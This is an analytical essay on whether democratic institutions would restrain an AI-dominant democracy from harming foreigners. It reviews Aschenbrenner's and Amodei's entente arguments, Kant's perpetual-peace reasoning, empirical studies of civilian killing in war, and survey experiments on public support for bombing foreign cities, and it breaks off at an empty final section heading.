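# Do democratic institutions restrain how a dominant power uses AI against outsiders?

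## Why is a democracy's dominance in AI said to be safer?

Many writers on AI policy think that one country, or a small group of allies, could get so far ahead in AI that no rival could resist it. A common argument is that, if this happens, it would be safer for the leading country to be a democracy. Democratic governments have to win elections, obey courts, answer to legislatures and live with a free press, which should make them less likely than dictatorships to abuse overwhelming power.

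Most of the people a dominant power would affect live outside it. *Outsiders* here are people who live outside a state's territory and are not its citizens, but whom its power affects. They cannot vote in its elections, and it is unclear how many of its laws protect them. A *dominant power* is a state, or a close alliance, whose military and AI capabilities no other state can match. No state fits that description in 2026, since the United States and China both have strong AI industries and nuclear weapons, so evidence about how a dominant democracy would behave must come from less extreme imbalances of power.

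### The case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued that a democracy's dominance in AI would be safer in his June 2024 manuscript *Situational Awareness*. His chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* begins by forecasting that superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans, would do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and compress decades of weapons development into a few years. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show the military value of a technological lead, which he puts at 20 to 30 years in that war. By his figures, the American-led coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost over 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and would probably be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

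He then argues that a dictator with this power could police the population with robots that never disobey, and so would no longer have to fear a coup or an uprising. The dictator's rule could become permanent. Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the right values are, and he prefers a democracy because he trusts error correction, experiment and competition. Kannegieter (2024), writing for the site Lawfare, objected that the manuscript's forecast of human-level AI by 2027 rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. The political argument can still hold if human-level AI arrives later, though, because it is about who should lead.

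Error correction is a stronger ground than a claim to better values, but it protects outsiders less. Voters who lose their jobs to a bad policy can vote out the government that adopted it, but a family abroad that loses its home to a mistaken air strike can't, and depends on someone inside the dominant state to notice the mistake and care about it. This weakness matters more because Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world.

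In the following chapter, *The Project*, Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States and its allies share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with other countries, including dictatorships, and commit not to use it offensively against them. In exchange, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept restrictions on how they use AI. They could not enforce the promise made to them. The stronger side might be kept to its word by the same institutions that Aschenbrenner relies on to check the government generally: constitutions, courts, checks and balances, and generals who refuse illegal orders. He would add the influence of allies, modeled on the wartime Quebec Agreement, which required Britain and the United States to get each other's consent before using nuclear weapons on anyone else.

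Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out a similar plan, which he calls an "entente strategy", in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI systems quickly and block or delay its adversaries' access to the same resources. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share in AI's benefits to countries that support it. More countries would join, until even the worst adversaries found it better to stop competing. Amodei wants this because he thinks democracies must avoid defeat by authoritarian states and should be in a position to prevent human rights abuses inside those states. He hopes for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Cold War ended.

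Outsiders appear in this plan mostly as beneficiaries. Amodei wants AI to bring medicine and economic growth to poor countries, and he imagines dissidents under dictatorships using AI advisers that censors can't block. But he describes the rule of law as a promise that societies make to their own citizens. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark reported that the entente idea was gaining support in American and allied national-security, AI safety and technology circles, and argued that it was a mistake even from the standpoint of US national security.

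### Whom the safeguards protect

Amodei's second essay on the subject, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), is much more pessimistic about democracies. Among the actors he fears might misuse AI to seize power, he ranks democracies with strong AI industries second, after the Chinese Communist Party. He writes that democracies normally have safeguards that keep their armed forces and intelligence services from being "turned inwards against their own population". His American examples are the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits when the army can enforce domestic law.

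Amodei thinks AI may get round these safeguards because it needs so few people. Repressive governments have always needed large numbers of soldiers, police and informers, and there are limits to how inhumane many of them are willing to be. With AI, one person or a handful might be able to run an army of autonomous drones without anyone else's cooperation. Amodei therefore wants hard limits on how AI is used at home. He regards domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as entirely illegitimate, and he would support new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment.

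Abroad, by contrast, Amodei wants democracies to match and outclass autocracies militarily, and to use intelligence services to disrupt and weaken them from within. If the United States and its allies achieved "predominance in powerful AI", he writes, they could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* calls this a double standard, in which surveillance and propaganda are forbidden at home but legitimate against autocratic adversaries. That goes somewhat further than Amodei does, since his general rule is that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries. He also wants an international taboo under which some large-scale AI surveillance, propaganda and offensive use of autonomous weapons would count as crimes against humanity.

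Such a taboo could protect a foreigner against a democracy. But Amodei wants democracies to set limits at home before they build it, he aims it chiefly at autocrats, and he names nobody who could enforce it against the dominant coalition. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) he returns to American domestic law, adding the First and Fifth Amendments and the statute on foreign intelligence surveillance to his list, and proposes that autonomous weapons should have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human commanders. How much that would protect outsiders depends on whether courts and legislatures take up their cases. The safeguards he names stop a government from turning its forces on its own people, but he leaves open whether anything comparable stops it from turning them on others.

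An essay in *Current Affairs* rejects the division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, on the grounds that the American military, which Amodei supplies, had just invaded one sovereign country while the US government was trying to starve another into submission. If that description is fair, it weakens the claim that a dominant democracy would be *safe* for outsiders. It does much less to weaken the claim that a democracy would be *safer* than a dictatorship with the same weapons, which is all a supporter of the entente needs to show. That comparative claim requires a reason to think democratic institutions affect how a state treats outsiders, and the oldest such reason dates from the eighteenth century.

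### Kant's argument from costs

Immanuel Kant argued in *On Perpetual Peace* (1795; trans. Ian Johnston, 2012) that a republican constitution could lead to lasting peace among states, because under it the government needs its subjects' consent to go to war. They will think very carefully before consenting, since they would have to do the fighting, pay for the war out of their own property, repair the devastation and carry a debt that might never end. A ruler who owns the state gives up none of his banquets, hunts or palaces, so he can decide on war for petty reasons.

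Kant used "republic" to mean a representative government whose executive is separate from its legislature. He thought democracy, by which he meant everyone ruling directly, was necessarily a form of despotism. Modern democracies are closer to his republics, so the argument applies to them too.

A great strength of Kant's argument is that it doesn't depend on citizens caring about outsiders. Citizens who refuse a war to save their own sons and savings also spare the people on the other side. But because this protection is a by-product of self-interest, it weakens when a war threatens citizens less. Kant saw part of this problem. He wanted to forbid states to borrow for foreign quarrels because credit made it too easy to go to war. In a passage from his *Philosophy of Law*, which the publisher Liberty Fund reprints as *Kant believed that citizens must give their free consent via their representatives*,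 he argues that citizens must agree to each war because the state will use their lives and property to fight it. This reasoning gives no say to the people the war will be fought against.

Kant also thought that a republican constitution was not enough. Kleingeld explains in *Kant's theory of peace* that Kant further required states to join a voluntary league for peace and to respect the human rights of foreigners as well as those of their own citizens. He also ruled out the use of assassins in war and forcible interference in another state's constitution. So Kant relied on rules about outsiders to secure much of what is owed to them, and did not expect the consent of a state's own citizens to secure all of it.

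### Three conditions, and a strike that costs nothing

The difference that democracy makes could lie in any of three places. *Procedures* are the ways in which a state makes its decisions, such as elections and votes in a legislature. *Rights* are limits on what it may do to anyone, whatever the majority prefers. *Values* are what citizens and elites believe. The three can come apart: a parliament may follow every procedure correctly and vote for a cruel war. Aschenbrenner leans mainly on procedures, while Amodei's red lines are closer to rights. (There is also the view, from theories of legitimacy and domination, that ruling people who have no say wrongs them even if nobody harms them.)

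In practice the argument relies on six features of democratic states: elections, legislatures, courts, a free press, professional armed forces and public values. None of the writers above offers a way to tell whether a given feature does anything for outsiders, so a home-made test will have to do. A feature restrains harm to outsiders only if the people who operate it

1. learn of the harm,
2. have a reason to object to it, and
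3. can stop it.

All three are necessary, but different people can supply them. A journalist, for example, may inform a legislator who has the power to stop the harm. Stopping a harm will often mean preventing the next one, because the first victims are usually beyond help.

Suppose the president of a dominant democracy orders a secret strike on a house in a distant country. Software has picked out the house from intercepted phone calls, a drone destroys it, and the family inside dies. The attacker loses nobody and spends very little. Such a strike doesn't require superintelligence, and AI already supported targeting in the Iran war.

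Voters don't meet the first condition while the secret is kept. If it leaks, they still lack the reason to object that Kant counted on, because no citizen has died and nobody's taxes have gone up. They may object because they think it wrong to kill a family, but then restraint depends on public values rather than on the losses to citizens that Kant relied on. They can act on that objection only at the next election, when they will also be voting on prices, schools and other issues.

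Legislators are in a better position to stop the strikes, since they can refuse money or change the law. Whether they know about the strikes depends on what the executive must tell them and whom the legislators it briefs may tell. Aschenbrenner writes in *The Project* that Congress, and even the vice-president, did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials of any AI equivalent. That would give senators a say over who runs the programme, but would not by itself inform them of individual strikes.

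If the law covers foreigners abroad, it gives judges a reason to object to a strike, whatever voters want. But judges learn of a strike only when somebody brings a case, and the surviving relatives may not know which state fired the missile. Reporters can tell everyone else about the strike if a source talks to them.

Officers and lawyers in the chain of command know about the strike before it happens, have a legal duty to refuse a plainly unlawful order, and can stop the strike by refusing. In principle, they are the only group that meets all three conditions from the start. But automation makes them less necessary, and those who remain may see the software's recommendation without seeing how weak the evidence behind it was.

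If the same raid had killed fifty of the attacker's own soldiers, the family in the house would have been in the same danger, but the soldiers' relatives would have wanted to know what the soldiers were doing there. The raid would have been harder to keep secret, and voters would have had Kant's reason to object.

### If AI ends the balance of power

The argument so far assumes that democratic institutions keep working, and an early objection is that overwhelming AI might stop them from doing so. A legislature can restrain a president because he needs money that it controls, and a court can restrain him because officials carry out its orders even against his wishes. Both restraints depend on his needing other people. A leader whose AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, and defeat anyone who resisted, could ignore both the legislature and the court. This could happen even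 in a country that was a good democracy when it took the lead. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) favours an American programme to build such systems, but says that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this" concentration of power. It recommends controls like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked.

Aschenbrenner replies that the American military could already kill nearly every civilian in the United States, or seize power, and the country's institutions have kept it from doing so. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks that superior force always overrides law. But a military coup would need a great many soldiers to go along with it, and Aschenbrenner's own account of dictatorship says that a single leader can have a perfectly obedient army once robots replace them. Amodei makes the same point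 about democracies when he says that trained humans are more likely than an automated drone army to object to an unlawful order. So Aschenbrenner's reply holds as long as the use of force still requires the consent of many people, and nobody knows how long a dominant democracy would keep it that way.

Outsiders have more to lose here than citizens do. When several states are strong, a government that wants to attack foreigners has to consider that rivals may arm them or retaliate on their behalf. Dominance by definition removes that protection, so outsiders have to rely on the dominant state's own institutions to restrain it. If the objection is right, the AI that makes the state dominant could weaken those institutions too.

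## Do democracies kill fewer foreign civilians in war?

Kant expected citizens who had to fight and pay for wars to refuse most of them. If he was right, republics should fight less than other states, whoever the opponent is. Political scientists have found a narrower pattern, the *democratic peace*, in which democracies almost never go to war with each other. *Triangulating War* (2018), an article that treats wars as links in a network of states, summarizes the research as finding that democracies are no less likely than other states to get into conflict in general.

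So whether the democratic peace protects outsiders depends on their own government. It does not protect people who live under a dictatorship, even though they had no say in choosing either their dictator or the dominant power's president.

Scholars also disagree about what keeps the peace between democracies. Some credit trade, open economies, membership of the same international organisations or a shared identity. If trade is the cause, a dictatorship that trades heavily with the dominant power might be better protected than a poor democracy that doesn't. Others doubt the statistics because the usual method treats each pair of states as independent evidence, even though wars spread from one pair to another. Germany's wars with France and Britain in 1914, for example, were not independent events.

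Rummel, in *Democracies Are Less Warlike Than Other Regimes* (1995), disputed the view that democracies fight as much as other states. He argued that the main studies imply the opposite, and that most of them only count wars, so a nation that lost a few dozen people scores the same as one that suffered a catastrophe. The complaint is reasonable, but his example measures a war by the nation's own losses. By that measure, the 1991 Gulf War was a small war for the American-led coalition and a catastrophe for Iraq. A state's own losses are the right measure for testing Kant's argument, but not for judging the harm to outsiders, which depends on how many people the state killed.

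### Desperate democracies

The best-known work on when states deliberately attack civilians is by the political scientist Alexander Downes. His *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006) analysed interstate wars between 1816 and 2003, using data that record whether each government targeted civilians, yes or no. The dataset covers 100 wars, according to *Tallying Collateral Damage* (2009), a post by the political scientist Charli Carpenter on the blog Duck of Minerva. By her account, a war counts as a case of targeting if it involved indiscriminate bombardment of cities, starvation blockades or sieges, massacres or forced relocation.

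Downes found two main causes of attacks on civilians: the wish to conquer territory, and desperation. An army that means to annex territory may kill or expel the inhabitants because they threaten its position now and could rebel later. Governments grow desperate when a war turns into a long struggle of attrition with heavy losses. They badly want to win and to lose fewer of their own soldiers, and attacking the enemy's civilians seems like a way to do both. His case study is the British blockade that starved Germany in the First World War.

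Downes (2007), in *Restraint or Propellant?*, examined how many civilians states killed in interstate wars from 1900 to 2003, rather than whether states targeted them. He found little support for the idea that democratic values reduce the number. Democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill over 50,000 noncombatants. They killed more civilians in wars of attrition than in other wars, and in wars of attrition they killed about as many as autocracies did, perhaps more.

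His explanation is close to Kant's argument turned around. A citizen who fears for his son has a reason to oppose a war before it starts. In the third year of the war, the same fear gives him a reason to accept the bombing or starving of enemy cities, if he thinks it will bring his son home sooner. An elected leader has to worry about such citizens more than a dictator does. In terms of the three conditions, citizens may know about the harm and be able to stop it, but their interests now tell them not to object. (Survey experiments have tested whether voters really would make this trade.)

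Downes calls the support for this explanation qualified, because his data did not confirm another prediction of the same theory. If leaders fear voters, they should pick easy wars, which they can win quickly and with few civilian deaths. Democracies also did not appear to kill fewer civilians in more recent wars, at least up to 2003.

### A study that found no difference

In *Covenants Without the Sword*, Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006) studied all interstate wars from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that regime type affects how many civilians a state kills deliberately. They also found that states that had signed the Hague and Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on the conduct of war, did not kill fewer civilians than states that hadn't, even when the signatory was a democracy or when both sides had signed.

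They estimated how many civilians each side killed on purpose and related that number to the state's score on a standard democracy scale, the treaties it had ratified, its relative power, its population and the kind of war it was fighting. They split the world wars into separate fronts because different states did most of the fighting in different places. They measured strategy as the share of a war that each side spent fighting in a particular way. For instance, the Boers switched to guerrilla warfare in July 1900, so their guerrilla warfare score for the Boer War of 1899 to 1902 is 70 percent.

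How many civilians states killed depended on the kind of war. They killed significantly more in wars of attrition, campaigns against guerrillas, long wars and wars with expansive aims. Valentino and colleagues think states kill civilians when they expect this to force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production, and that democracies and dictatorships can both reason this way. The results held when they left out the world wars.

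Finding no evidence of a difference doesn't prove that there isn't one. The death counts are poor and could hide a modest effect. Strachan (2008) complained in *Victims of War*, a review of Downes's later book, that nobody knows the civilian death toll of the First World War even to the nearest million. But a very large difference in favour of democracies should have shown up in at least one of these two studies, and it didn't.

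### Why the results differ

Valentino and colleagues say that most of their findings agree with Downes's 2006 article, and they trace the disagreements partly to measurement. Downes recorded whether a state targeted civilians at all, while they counted the dead. This matters because a few very large cases account for so much of the killing. Suppose that democracies kill almost no civilians in most of their wars but bomb or starve whole cities in two or three. Across all of those wars, they may look no different from other states on average, but they may look worse than autocracies if you count only the same wars that had more than 50,000 civilian deaths, as Downes did in 2007.

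The studies also count different states. Downes dropped states that he judged unable to kill enemy civilians. This makes sense because a small country overrun in a week isn't showing restraint when it fails to bomb the enemy's capital. Valentino and colleagues kept every combatant and adjusted for relative power instead, because they thought the ability to kill civilians was hard to judge objectively. That ability may also depend partly on policy, since a state may have no bombers because it decided not to build them.

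Valentino and colleagues compare democracies and autocracies in similar wars. If autocracies more often fight to annex their neighbours, some of the harm they do will appear in the results as an effect of war aims, and democracy will get no credit for avoiding such wars. This comparison is right for predicting how a democracy will behave once it is fighting a certain war. But an outsider choosing which kind of state should be dominant would also want to know which wars it will start, and the study may underrate democracy for that purpose.

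Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) is more favourable to democracies. It found that democracies that have ratified a treaty on the laws of war are more likely to comply with it, whereas ratification makes no difference to how non-democracies behave. Morrow treats a democracy's ratification as a signal that it intends to keep to the rules, so the democracies that ratify may be the ones that would have behaved better even without the treaty.

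This can be consistent with the finding that treaties save no civilians, even when democracies sign them, partly because Morrow studied compliance across several issues, and states can follow the rules on some and break them on others. They comply less where individual soldiers can more easily commit violations on their own. A single soldier can shoot a prisoner, but using poison gas takes a decision higher up. A democracy could therefore have a good average record and still comply poorly with the rules that protect civilians.

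An army can also kill many civilians without breaking the law. The rule of *noncombatant immunity* forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, but the rule of *proportionality* allows an attack that will kill civilians as a side effect, provided the expected harm is not excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Valentino and colleagues counted only deliberate killing, so a state that killed thousands of civilians in lawful strikes could look harmless in their data.

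All these studies also rate a state's democracy as a whole, so they cannot show whether elections, courts or something else made the difference. Other research examines these components separately.

### Mass killing by autocracies

Many of the worst atrocities of the twentieth century happened outside wars between states. Dictatorships were responsible for Stalin's terror, the famine caused by Mao's Great Leap Forward and the Khmer Rouge massacres in Cambodia. Valentino and colleagues cite statistical studies by Rummel, Barbara Harff, Christian Davenport and others that link regime type to repression and genocide, but they also cite one by Matthew Krain that found no consistent relationship between regime type and the onset or severity of genocide. Lacina, in *Explaining the Severity of Civil Wars*, found that democracy was more strongly correlated with fewer combat deaths in civil wars than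 economic development or military strength was.

Much of this evidence is about how states treat people under their own rule. Stalin, Mao and the Khmer Rouge killed mainly their own subjects, and the wars Lacina studied were civil wars. A government that needs its people's votes has an obvious reason not to starve them, but that reason does not apply to foreigners. So we cannot assume that outsiders would benefit from the whole gap between democracies and autocracies in mass killing.

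Most of the Jews whom Nazi Germany murdered had lived outside Germany before the war, and Germany also killed vast numbers of Polish and Soviet civilians. Imperial Japan massacred civilians in China. These victims were outsiders, and they died because an autocracy had the power to conquer them. No democracy in the twentieth century tried to exterminate a foreign people on the scale of the Holocaust. This is probably the best historical evidence for preferring a democracy as the dominant power, and it concerns the worst outcomes, which matter most when nobody else can intervene. However, the evidence comes from a handful of regimes, and most autocracies have done nothing of the kind.

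The record of democracies looks worse once colonial wars are included. Britain, France and the United States fought brutal ones while they had elected governments at home, and datasets of interstate wars leave most of these out. Downes's dataset consists of interstate conflicts, but he also considers colonial wars and insurgencies in his book, according to a Carnegie Council review.

### Wars against much weaker opponents

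A dominant democracy would seldom be as desperate as Britain was in 1917. In *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), Downes discusses two wars closer to a dominant democracy's position, the 1991 Gulf War and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Civilians died in both, but the attackers did not aim to kill them. Downes argues that the attackers won so quickly and decisively that they did not have to choose between victory and their beliefs against targeting civilians.

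If he is right, a large lead in AI could make deliberate attacks on civilians less likely, because a state that is winning easily has little to gain from them. Outsiders would then be protected by the state's military superiority, perhaps with some help from democratic values. But the same superiority would make wars easier to start, and a democracy that kept its own losses low by relying on machines might start more of them. It could then kill more civilians in total, even if it killed fewer in each war.

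A war against a weak opponent may also last a long time. The invasion of Iraq took weeks, but the insurgency that followed lasted for years, and Valentino and colleagues found that campaigns against guerrillas were among those with the most deliberate killing. Israel has an elected government and far stronger armed forces than Hamas. It began its campaign in Gaza after Hamas killed close to 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. Hathaway (2024) reports in *War Unbound* that the campaign had killed more than 30,000 people by March 2024, an estimated two-thirds of them women and children. The studies above end in 2003 and Hamas is not a state, so their datasets would not capture a war like this. Great military superiority and elections together are therefore not enough to keep the number of deaths low, though the death toll does not show how many of the dead Israel killed deliberately.

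The legal distinction between deliberate and unintended killing may matter little to the people being bombed. Duck of Minerva gives Carpenter's rough estimate, from Downes's data, that unintended deaths made up 17% of civilian deaths in interstate wars between 1823 and 1900 and 59% since 1990. The number rose from 84 a year to 1,688. Her method is crude, as she acknowledges, because it counts all the civilian deaths a state causes in a war as unintended if the state did not target civilians in that war, and none of them if it did. Her figures also imply that deaths in wars with deliberate targeting rose from about 400 a year to nearly 1,200, so the growing share of unintended deaths does not mean that states deliberately kill fewer civilians than in the nineteenth century. The figures cover all states, not only democracies, but they suggest that a state could stop deliberately attacking civilians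 and still kill a great many.

Dominance would also weaken reciprocity, a restraint that comes from outside the state. Reciprocity is central to Morrow's account, in which each side obeys the rules partly because the other can answer a violation with one of its own. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, writes that international law works only to the extent that the parties can enforce it on themselves. A country that cannot reach the dominant power's cities and holds none of its soldiers prisoner has very little means of enforcing the law.

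The other restraint is punishment by third parties. Appel and Prorok (2018), also studying interstate wars from 1900 to 2003, found that states kill fewer civilians when their allies and trading partners include strong states that have ratified treaties against targeting noncombatants. They think this is because such states are likely to impose sanctions. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, an article about the role of democracies that are not fighting, argues that combatants obey the law when they expect enough outside coercion.

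Democracies can also protect outsiders by restraining other states' wars. This works best on states that need their partners. Allies might influence a dominant democracy by refusing it bases, trade or intelligence, and Aschenbrenner hopes for something like this when he proposes to give allies a say. But if the allies depend on the dominant power for security and AI, they will find it hard to punish it, and most of the pressure will have to come from its own voters.

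## Do voters object to killing foreign civilians?

Voters can restrain a dominant democracy only if they mind when it kills foreigners. Downes's explanation of democracies' record in wars of attrition assumes that voters mind this less than losing their own soldiers. The political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this assumption with a survey experiment, giving randomly chosen groups of Americans different versions of a story and comparing their answers.

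Earlier polls suggested that Americans were growing more reluctant to bomb civilians. In August 1945, 85 percent approved of President Truman's decision to drop atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By 2015 only 46 percent thought it had been right, according to Stanford University's *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). Some scholars took the decline as evidence of a *nuclear taboo*, a norm that makes using nuclear weapons first unthinkable, whatever the military advantage. Westberg (2017) cites a 2010 survey in which 57 percent of Americans said their country should use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, and 20 percent said it never should. But respondents in these polls did not have to choose between the bomb and an invasion that would kill thousands of American soldiers, the choice Truman's government believed it faced.

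### Twenty thousand soldiers or a city

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, applied Truman's choice to a present-day war. In July 2015 the polling company YouGov showed a representative sample of Americans a mock news story. According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (2017), the story began with the United States imposing severe sanctions on Iran for violating the nuclear agreement. Iran responded by attacking an American aircraft carrier and killing 2,403 military personnel, the same death toll as Pearl Harbor, though the story didn't mention the parallel. American air strikes then destroyed Iran's nuclear infrastructure, air defences and air force, but Iran refused to surrender unconditionally, so the president ordered an invasion. A few months later the fighting had stalled and 10,000 American soldiers were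 dead.

At this point the military chiefs gave the president two options. He could continue the ground war and take Tehran, which would kill 20,000 Americans, or attack the Iranian city of Mashhad. The story was explicit that the attack would deliberately kill civilians to shock the Iranian government into surrendering.

Every group read the same figure for American deaths, and only the attack on Mashhad varied. Between the ground war and a conventional air strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, 67 percent of respondents preferred the strike. The share was 56 percent for a nuclear strike that would kill the same number, and just under 48 percent for a nuclear strike that would kill two million.

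Sagan and Valentino also asked whether people would approve if the president ordered the nuclear strike, even if they would have chosen the ground war. About 60 percent approved, whether the strike would kill 100,000 people or two million.

Sagan called the 60 percent approval for killing two million people the study's most shocking finding. Less than half of the respondents wanted the strike, and at least 11 percent must have preferred the ground war but still been ready to back the president. Approval is the more worrying figure for outsiders, because a president who wants to bomb a city doesn't need voters to ask for it, as long as they don't turn against him afterwards.

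The gap between 67 and 56 percent suggests that some Americans are especially averse to nuclear weapons, although a taboo should produce a much larger gap. The conventional strike is the cleaner test of noncombatant immunity because it involves no nuclear weapons, and two-thirds of respondents chose to violate that principle.

Republicans, older people and supporters of the death penalty were more willing to use nuclear weapons. Women were at least as willing as men, and more willing in some versions of the scenario. A large majority of those who favoured the nuclear strike said the Iranian people were partly responsible because they had not overthrown their government. This view is alarming for anyone who lives under a dictatorship, since Iranians can't vote out their supreme leader.

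### Changing the question

Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, argued that the survey exaggerated Americans' willingness to kill civilians because it offered only two options, both terrible, and left out law and morality. They reran the experiment through YouGov on 2,500 Americans, with the same story and a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, but changed the questions for some groups. They described the results in *Americans to Trump*, published by OpenGlobalRights.

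One group read the original wording and answered on a six-point scale from continuing the ground war to striking the city. A majority of this group, 57 percent, leaned towards the strike. Carpenter and Montgomery describe the strike as saturation bombing, so the closest comparison is with Sagan and Valentino's conventional strike, which 67 percent had preferred. Support was lower even with the original wording, perhaps because the sample or the year was different.

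Another group was first asked how strongly they agreed that it is wrong to attack civilians intentionally. Support for the strike in that group fell to 46 percent. A third group could say in their own words what they would do as president, and only 34 percent chose the strike. Nearly half rejected both options. They wanted to withdraw, negotiate or bomb only military targets, or said they would never have entered the war.

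Carpenter and Montgomery also asked respondents whether deliberately attacking civilians is legal. About 80 percent knew that it isn't, and 45 percent of those who knew preferred the strike, compared with 72 percent of those who got the law wrong. This comparison is weaker evidence than the others because the researchers couldn't randomly assign who knew the law, and people who already find the bombing repugnant may be more inclined to assume that it's illegal. But the researchers also told some respondents what the law was, and Carpenter writes in Duck of Minerva's *Americans Oppose Killing Civilians. Reports Saying Otherwise Are Wrong* (2019) that legal cues turned the majority for saturation bombing into a minority.

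Asking respondents one moral question beforehand changed some minds, which shows that people hold the norm against attacking civilians, but many who hold it were ready to set it aside. About 80 percent of those asked the question agreed that attacking civilians is always wrong. If 46 percent of this group then leaned towards the strike, at least a quarter of the group must have called such attacks wrong and then favoured one.

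The Harvard Crimson (2017) reported that Sagan said in a talk at Harvard that approval of nuclear use had stayed strong even when diplomacy was an equal alternative. Carpenter and Montgomery's open-ended question let respondents choose diplomacy, withdrawal, or any other way out they could think of. Real presidents usually have such options, so 34 percent is probably a better guide than 57 percent to what Americans would want their government to do. However, someone who answers "negotiate" has not said what should happen if the negotiations fail and soldiers keep dying, which Sagan and Valentino's respondents had to decide.

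The two pairs of researchers also disagree about revenge. Sagan and Valentino inferred a desire for retribution partly from respondents who agreed that Iranians shared the blame. Carpenter and Montgomery read people's written explanations for their choices, and found that only 12 percent of those who preferred the strike wrote that the victims deserved it or that America should bomb them all. With the open-ended question, the figure was 6 percent. Perhaps many people will agree that foreigners are partly to blame when a survey suggests it, but would not have given this as their reason.

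Surveys may change the attitudes they are meant to measure. Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen (2020) found in *Breaking Bad?* that asking Americans for their preferences about war crimes weakened their understanding of their country's legal and ethical obligations. Telling people the results of earlier surveys could also inflate support for war crimes, so headlines about public support for bombing cities might slightly increase that support.

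In an exchange with their critics, *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* (2020), Sagan and Valentino restated their conclusion that most Americans' commitment to noncombatant immunity is shallow "when provoked, and in conditions where saving U.S. soldiers is at stake". Most of the proposals in the open-ended responses that Carpenter and Montgomery collected would have ended or avoided the ground war, and with it the need to choose between soldiers and civilians. These responses therefore don't contradict a claim about what people will accept when they believe there is no other way to save the soldiers.

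Carpenter and Montgomery expect that most Americans would oppose such a strike in a real war, because politicians, human rights groups and international organisations would remind them of the law. But other people would argue for the strike, and the reminders in the experiment came from one side only. Sagan and Valentino (2025), in *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, later studied how people respond to conflicting information about nuclear use. They argue that a message against nuclear use must meet three conditions to be most effective, so mentioning the Geneva Conventions may not be enough alone.

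The 2017 result still holds in a narrower form. About half of Americans, somewhat more or less depending on the wording, will choose to kill 100,000 foreign civilians if they believe the alternative is 20,000 dead American soldiers. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that most Americans *want* to bomb cities in such a war. The replication tested which option people preferred when 100,000 would die, so it doesn't show whether 60 percent would approve if a president had already decided to kill two million.

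### Other wars and other publics

Haworth, Sagan and Valentino (2019) asked Americans about a preventive strike on North Korea in *What Do Americans Really Think about Conflict with Nuclear North Korea?* Some respondents read about a conventional attack and others about a nuclear one, and the estimated civilian deaths in North and South Korea ranged from 15,000 to 1.5 million. Most did not want President Trump to resume threatening an attack. But the researchers were disturbed by a large hawkish minority whose support for a strike hardly changed when they read information that experts would expect to reduce it.

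Carpenter points out in her post that 77 percent opposed killing civilians, whatever the weapon. She is right that this majority deserved more attention than the minority. But a preventive war is a poor test of how much people care about enemy civilians, because people have many other reasons to oppose one. North Korea had not attacked first, no American army was stuck in a long ground war there, and the dead would have included an ally's civilians. Still, the result suggests that American voters are much less permissive when their country would be starting the war.

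Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022), in *Kettles of Hawks*, ran a survey experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Israel to test whether American attitudes are unusual among democracies. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons and to kill civilians, Americans and the French were about equal, and the British were consistently the least willing. In all four countries, a majority or nearly a majority would support using nuclear weapons when they were more effective than conventional ones. Absolute prohibitions on using nuclear weapons or targeting civilians did little to shape opinion.

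However, support declined in every country when more civilians would die as a side effect, so these voters gave some weight to foreign lives. They accepted civilian deaths when the military advantage was large enough, which is closer to the legal rule of proportionality than to noncombatant immunity. Voters differed in how much weight they gave foreign lives, and those who cared more about compatriots than foreigners, or who believed more in retribution, were more hawkish.

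Voters also seem to care how the target country's government behaves. Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks (2020) found that people are more willing to support military action against a state that violates human rights than against one that respects them. A later replication got the same result, whether or not the target state was an ally. The motive may be humanitarian, but a war might kill the people whom their government already mistreats rather than free them, and foreign voters can support it without their consent.

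None of this shows that democratic publics care more about outsiders than other publics do. All four countries in *Kettles of Hawks* are democracies, so comparing them can't show how democracies differ from autocracies. A proper test would present the same story to, for example, Americans, Russians and Chinese. Smetana and Onderco (2023) surveyed Russians in *From Moscow With a Mushroom Cloud?*, but they asked about using nuclear weapons in a conflict with NATO. NATO could retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas Iran in Sagan and Valentino's story could not. Russians who oppose nuclear use against NATO may simply fear retaliation, so their answers can't be compared with Americans' answers about Mashhad.

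Even when surveys ask identical questions, people living under a dictatorship may be afraid to disagree with their government, or may have heard only its side. Comparing private values would also ignore that an elected government has more reason to care what its public thinks. If Russians and Americans had the same attitudes to foreign civilians, those attitudes could still restrain Washington more than Moscow. They could also restrain Washington less, if voters wanted a harsher war than the government did.

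### The Iran war of 2026

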